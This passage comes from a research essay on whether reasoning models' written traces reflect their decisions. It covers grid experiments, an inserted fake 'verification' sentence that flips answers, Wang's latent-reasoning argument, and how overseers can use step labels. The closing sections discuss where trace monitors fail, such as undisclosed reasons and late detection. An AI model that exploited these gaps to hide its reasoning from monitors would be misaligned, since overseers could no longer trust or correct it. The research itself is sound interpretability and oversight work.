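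This lead is easy to over-interpret. A preference can settle early because the first guess happened to be right, and even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was still an 8.9% chance of a later change. The probability did not stay permanently above 0.8 until 65% of the way through. The textual measure is also strict, since it requires a concluding sentence after which the text mentions no other move. The preference settled before the text mentioned any candidate move in only 37% of decisions, so in most cases the text was already discussing possible moves.

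A useful control would be to have another model predict the move from the same partial traces. If it could do so equally early, the text would already contain the relevant information, and the original model would only be late to state the move. If it could not, the original model would have settled on the move before its text revealed it.

### What happens when the preference changes?

The model changed its preferred move six times on average before committing to one. In the 46 decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined most closely, its preference switched from a poor move to one of the best moves 182 times and from one of the best moves to a poor one 161 times, so the changes were not mainly corrections.

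The changes also didn't usually follow a better understanding of the grid. At each point, the researchers asked the model about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Across 682 changes of preference, the correctness of any of the six answers changed only 14 times. In three failures they studied separately, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway.

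Although the 12 unsupervised sentence clusters hardly matched labels for what the sentences do, they are related to these changes. Where the preference changed, four of the clusters were 1.33 to 1.65 times as common as expected by chance. These four were more common both when the change improved the move and when it made the move worse, so they seem to reflect revision in general rather than the discovery of errors, which a name such as "error correction" would have hidden.

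The clusters are still poor detectors of revision. The preference changes in about 4.6% of all sentences, and in only about 7.6% (1.65 × 4.6%) of sentences in the cluster most closely related to these changes.

After the model had settled on a preference, it wrote less about the layout of the grid and more about working out the route. It also used words related to checking 3.7 times as often. Much of the visible checking therefore came after the preference had formed, as one would expect if most checks confirm an existing preference.

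### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues show that the reasoning text affects the model's decision and is not just a delayed report of it. They combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. In 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, and gave the move that matched the actual grid 0.13 to 0.17.

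The result for the shortest excerpts is puzzling because the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning gave its move a probability of about 0.6 or more, while the eventual move averaged 0.35 over the same stretch of the original traces. The pairs may have included many moves that the model already favoured. For instance, when the final choice was "right", that move had a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. The effect of longer excerpts is easier to explain, since the model may rely on the borrowed reasoning's description of another position instead of reading the grid again.

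The researchers could also change the model's preferred move by adding a single sentence, in which the model appears to double-check the grid and then names its second choice as the correct move. The preference switched every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

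The inserted sentence looks like verification, and a program that labels steps would probably label it that way, but no check took place. A sentence can strongly influence the answer even if the step it describes never happened, so measuring influence by resampling or inserting text does not establish that a step labelled "verification" verifies anything.

Changes to the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens or fewer before the forced answer, where a small network could predict fairly well how decided the model was:

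| Change to the activations | Switches to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a few dimensions with those from another trace | 0% |
| Replace the entire activations of the 12 tokens at the best layer | 20.8% |

This does not show that text matters more than activations in general, because a model can act on text only through the activations it computes from that text. Borrowed reasoning changes all of those activations, while the edits changed at most 12 tokens and left hundreds of earlier ones intact, from which the model could still recover its original choice. The researchers also chose this location because it shows how settled the model's choice of move is, which is different from showing what that choice is. A property that is easy to read from a set of activations can therefore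 still be hard to change by steering them.

The two main findings, that the text affects the model's answer and that it lags behind the decision, are compatible because they concern different parts of the trace. The model reads everything it has written so far, and this text shapes which answer it favours. Once it has settled on an answer, it may take several hundred more tokens to state it. In the invented trace, sentences 6 and 7 contain everything needed to reach 40, and sentence 8 only states it. Deleting sentence 8 would hardly affect the answer, but changing "ten such runs" to "nine such runs" in sentence 7 probably would.

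### Is the real reasoning hidden?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default treat reasoning as a path through the model's internal states, and the trace as a partial view of that path. Wang compares this view with two alternatives: that the visible text carries the reasoning, and that extra text helps mainly by giving the model more computation.

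He cites several kinds of evidence. Traces often omit what influenced an answer. Activations can be used to predict whether an answer will be correct before this is clear from the text, and changing a few internal features can improve reasoning without a written trace. On some tasks, replacing a trace with meaningless filler tokens preserves much of its benefit, which supports the explanation based on computation but is also evidence against the one based on the text.

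Wang adds experiments that compare methods that act on the text, the activations or the amount of computation, given equal resources. Methods that act on activations did best on school mathematics, by 1.9 points. The model also scored 4.9 points higher when he kept the relevant internal states and corrupted the text than when he kept the text and removed those states. Text methods did best on questions that require looking up several facts, by 2.3 points, but that set-up required the model to use its written plan. Extra computation did best on the harder MATH problems, by 3.4 points. These problems are the most like those used in most research on reasoning behaviours, so even Wang's own results do not favour the latent view there.

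The best reply is that the text is part of the process as well as a view of it. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. It can carry out longer calculations by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, as Wang accepts. For such problems, the trace works like the paper a person uses for long division. The person's thinking is not on the paper, but changing a digit there changes the answer. The borrowed reasoning in the grid experiments had this kind of effect.

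Wang says that his view would lose support if edits to the text repeatedly had more effect than matched edits to the activations. The grid experiments point that way, but they don't meet his condition because they compare a change to a whole stretch of text with a change to only 12 tokens. For now, it seems most reasonable to treat the trace as a working record that the model uses but that is incomplete and sometimes late. The reply shows that the model needs some written record for long calculations, but not that the words in it mean what a reader would take them to mean.

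### What can a label tell someone who oversees a model?

People increasingly read traces, or have another model read them, to detect mistakes and misbehaviour. A label such as "verification" mainly helps these readers find the steps worth reading. It shows only that a step looks like a check, so they still have to see whether the check recalculated anything, whether a value changed, and whether later steps used the new value. In the invented trace, the change from 50 to 40 is better evidence of a working check than the words "Let me check".

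Labels for doubt also give some information about whether a step is correct. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that 78.1% of steps were correct when the reasoning model's comments on them were favourable, compared with 66.2% when the comments were uncertain and 45.6% when they were negative. An overseer could use such comments to decide which steps to examine first. But nearly half of the steps with negative comments were correct, and more than a fifth of those with favourable comments were incorrect.

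Counting behaviours is less useful, because a trace with many checks may come from a careful model, a difficult problem or a habit of using phrases that sound like checking. Counting errors is also misleading, because reasoning models abandon most of their erroneous steps before the final answer.

Labels cannot rule out that the model chose its answer for a reason it did not write down. A monitor that waits for a decision to appear in the text may also react late, although in the grid experiments the decision still appeared before the move. Wang accepts that traces are easier to monitor when a harmful action requires step-by-step work, since the model must then write some of it down. Traces offer less protection when the model could make the same choice without writing anything.

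Li and colleagues also worry that traces may be least faithful where they help the model most, but their evidence depends on one planning benchmark, ProsQA. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, writing a trace improved accuracy more where their measure of agreement between text and internal signal was lower (a correlation of −0.42). Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, so there is little evidence of a general conflict between usefulness and faithfulness.

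An overseer could also use the planted-error test suggested earlier for steering to measure how far to trust a model's checks. Suppose that, in 100 traces with one altered number each, the model checks the altered step in 80 but corrects the number in only 20. A step labelled "verification" in that model's traces would have a one in four chance of catching such an error. Another model might check only 30 of the altered steps and correct 27. Its checks would be far more reliable, even though its traces would make it look less careful.
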